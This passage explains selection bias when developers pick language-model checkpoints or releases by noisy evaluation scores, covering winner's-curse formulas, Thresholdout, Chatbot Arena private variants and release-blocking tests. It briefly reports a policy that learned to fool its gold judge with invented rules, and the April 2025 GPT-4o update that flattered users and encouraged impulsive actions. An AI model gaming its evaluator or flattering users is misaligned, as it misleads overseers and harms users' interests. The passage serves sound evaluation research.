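| 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Keeping the prompts secret doesn't reduce selection bias, because the bias comes from sampling noise and would remain even if no developer had ever tuned a model to the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about public leaderboards, where the bias inflates scores near the top and deflates those near the bottom.

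Real differences between the checkpoints reduce the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a system that tries several changes and picks the one with the best measured result. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the 1.54 from above (or the matching number for another set size). Then

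overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ, and

real gain over the average candidate = h² × σ × κ.

With ten checkpoints and 500 comparisons each, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Overstatement | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2.24 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4.47 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

In the top row, every checkpoint is equally good, so the choice does no harm to the model and only the reported score is wrong. In the other rows, the developer gets a better model than a random pick would give, but one that is not as good as its score suggests.

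The bias can be worse when a developer accepts a change only if it seems to help. Suppose a change makes the policy 2 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain will be about 1 point on average, which is about 3 points too favourable.

### Shared prompts and similar checkpoints

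The figure of 3.4 points assumes that the ten scores have independent errors. If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, as in the protocol for win rates, part of the luck is common to all of them. An easy batch of prompts raises all ten scores together and doesn't affect which one is highest. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement shrinks to

κ × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

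That is 2.4 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 points for 0.9. The common luck still affects the reported score, with a standard error of 2.1 points at a correlation of 0.9, but this is ordinary sampling error, as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Neighbouring checkpoints also write similar responses, so their errors are more alike than those of distant ones. If ten checkpoints consist of five pairs with nearly identical scores, choosing among them is like choosing among five, and the chosen checkpoint's score is overstated by 2.6 points when each pair has separate prompts. Saving checkpoints twice as often therefore doesn't double the number of independent chances for a high score by luck.

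In a real run, a developer doesn't know the correlations in advance but can estimate their effect by resampling. *SOTA or Luck?* repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the benchmark, re-ranks all the models on it, and uses the results to correct each score for selection. It also records how often each model takes each rank. If the checkpoints at steps 300 and 400 each came first in about half of the resamples, the data would not support a choice between them. Resampling needs no new judgements, but it can't reveal an error the judge makes on every prompt.

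### How hard selection presses

Choosing the best of k checkpoints is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of responses, so the same formula measures how strong the selection is. The KL divergence from a random pick is log k − (k − 1)/k, which is 1.4 nats for ten checkpoints and 3.6 for 100. Aouad and colleagues derived the limit σ√(2K) for gold gains, where K is this divergence, and it also limits how much luck can add to the chosen checkpoint's score. With ten checkpoints and a standard error of 2.24 points, luck can add at most 3.7 points on average, and it actually adds 3.4.

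Training applies far more optimization pressure than checkpoint selection. The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained moved 6 or 10 nats from their starting point on each short continuation. Over 500 prompts, 10 nats per response comes to 5,000 nats, while choosing among ten checkpoints adds 1.4 nats in total. Training can also produce a new trick over thousands of updates, whereas selection can only choose among existing models.

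For the same reason, choosing among k checkpoints can make a given kind of checkpoint at most k times as likely to be picked as it would be at random. If one checkpoint in 1,000 would fool the gold judge, choosing among ten raises the risk of picking one to at most one in 100. This limit helps little when such checkpoints are common. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a policy learned to get high scores from the gold judge with invented rules, choosing by gold score would have favoured the copies that did this best.

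The damage is therefore small when a developer chooses once among a few checkpoints, each scored on many prompts, and the real differences between them are larger than the noise. It can grow when selection is repeated, because if each of 20 rounds picks the best of ten models and the next round starts from the winner, the selection can add up to 28 nats. A developer who adjusts the data, the rubric and the KL penalty after every look at the gold scores is slowly training on those scores by hand.

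### Remedies and what they cost

The most dependable remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one gold set and report its score on another. Only the winner needs a second score. Scoring ten checkpoints on 500 prompts takes 5,000 comparisons, and scoring the winner on 500 new prompts adds 10%. The new score has no selection bias, although its margin of error is still 4.4 points either way. If the developer has only 500 prompts in total, splitting them in half raises the standard error of each score used for choosing from 2.2 to 3.2 points, which makes the choice worse.

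The reporting set stays free of selection bias only if its result can't change the choice. If a developer dislikes the new score and tries the runner-up on the same prompts, the reporting set becomes a second selection set. New prompts also don't correct the judge's own biases, so a different judge or a sample of human ratings is a stronger check.

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts takes no extra work and, as shown above, reduces the bias. If two leading checkpoints have close scores, a developer can also have the judge compare their responses directly instead of comparing each with a third model's. This requires new judgements for every pair compared.

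Smoothing relies on quality usually changing gradually between checkpoints. Averaging each score with its two neighbours lowers the standard error from 2.24 to 1.29 points if their errors are independent. Ten checkpoints give eight such averages, and the highest is at most 1.8 points too high on average. But smoothing also flattens a real peak, since true win rates of 60, 64 and 60 average only 61.3. Nor does it remove errors that the checkpoints share because they were tested on the same prompts.

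Limiting how often developers consult a test set addresses a different problem, which arises when each result influences what they try next. Suppose a developer asks 20 yes-or-no questions of a gold set and lets each answer decide the next change to the model. Depending on the answers, the developer could end up with any of 2²⁰, or about a million, different models. With 500 comparisons, the upper limit on the average overstatement is then 11.8 points, compared with 5.5 points for 20 checkpoints fixed in advance. A developer who isn't trying to exploit the test will normally stay far below these limits, but exact scores reveal more than yes-or-no answers.

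Organisers of machine learning competitions have the same trouble with entrants who submit repeatedly. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that organisers often round the scores or restrict the number of submissions, with little theory about how well this works. They designed a leaderboard algorithm with proven guarantees and tested it on real entries to a competition on the website Kaggle. A training team that strictly limits its gold evaluations may check too rarely to find the gold peak.

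### A test set that can be used again

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to answer many questions from one held-out set without letting the analyst learn its quirks. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
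2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with a little random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. The noise ensures that no single held-out example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can't learn much about individual examples can't fit a model to them. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting.

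Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment to show the danger of ordinary reuse of held-out data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but about 50% on fresh data.

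The 63% can be calculated from the selection rule. To be selected, an attribute needed a correlation at least one standard error from zero in both sets, with the same sign. About 5% of useless attributes pass that test by luck, which is 500 out of 10,000. In the held-out set, each of these shifts the classifier's total towards the right answer by about 0.015. Together they shift it by 7.6, and the total has a standard deviation of 22, so 63% of examples fall on the right side.

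Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy, the same margin as its threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

A developer could apply the idea to checkpoints by using one gold set freely and accessing another only through Thresholdout, because the proof allows the first estimate to come from any source. However, to guarantee ten answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, the theorem requires about four million comparisons in the second set. Ten separate sets of 1,200 comparisons, or 12,000 in total, would give the same assurance. By these formulas, the reusable set saves data only beyond roughly 3,000 questions. The constants in the proof are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings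 in their own experiment, but for a handful of decisions fresh prompts are the simpler choice.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million votes and 243 models from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and found that some companies tested many private variants and published a score only for the one they released.

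Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's appeared just before it released Llama 4, and its total rises to 43 if Arena's separate vision leaderboard is included. The researchers identified the variants by asking the models who had trained them, a reasonable but not certain method. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

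They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap corresponds to a 55% win rate for the higher-rated version and may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

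In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for only ten variants. The operators, now called Arena, disputed these gains. In their own simulation, 50 tests of identical models with 3,000 votes each produced a bias of about 11 points. This figure is plausible because the normal approximation used above gives about 14 points, or slightly less if some votes are ties.

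Much of the disagreement is about what counts as error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the simulation mixes sampling luck with real differences between variants. A benchmark is supposed to find a variant that is truly better, so this is a fair objection to calling all 50 points error. But a company with 27 attempts still has an advantage over one with a single attempt, because it can find the variant that Arena's voters like best. Singh and colleagues simulated a case in which this advantage puts a weaker family of models above a stronger one.

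The model that voters like best may not be the one other users need. Meta's model on Arena was a version customised for human preference. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they then added the publicly released version as well. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted their statement on his weblog, argued that leaving scores unpublished hides useful information about how well a company's attempts usually turn out.

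Fresh votes remove the luck but not this advantage. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release. If the earlier votes stay in the average, a bias of 11 points from 3,000 old votes falls only to 6.6 after 2,000 new ones. It disappears only if the old votes are left out. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants and marks their scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and publication of every score.

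Companies with access to votes and prompts can train for the leaderboard, which is a stronger pressure than selection. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

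### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release decision is also a selection, usually between a new model and the current one. In April 2025, OpenAI chose a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, with responses aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model passed its review.

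Results generally looked good on the offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

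The trial measured whether users liked the responses, and flattery can raise that score. A larger trial would probably have given the same result with more confidence, so the error wasn't a winner's curse. The trial was also a poor gold judgement by the conditions set out earlier. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the training had optimised. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment and published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

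The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

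### Tests that can stop a release

A test that can block a launch compares one model with a fixed standard rather than picking the highest scorer from several. But if a developer keeps revising a model until it passes, each version gets another chance to pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. Fresh test cases prevent the developer from fitting the model to the old ones, but they don't remove these repeated chances, so the standard has to become stricter as the number of attempts grows.
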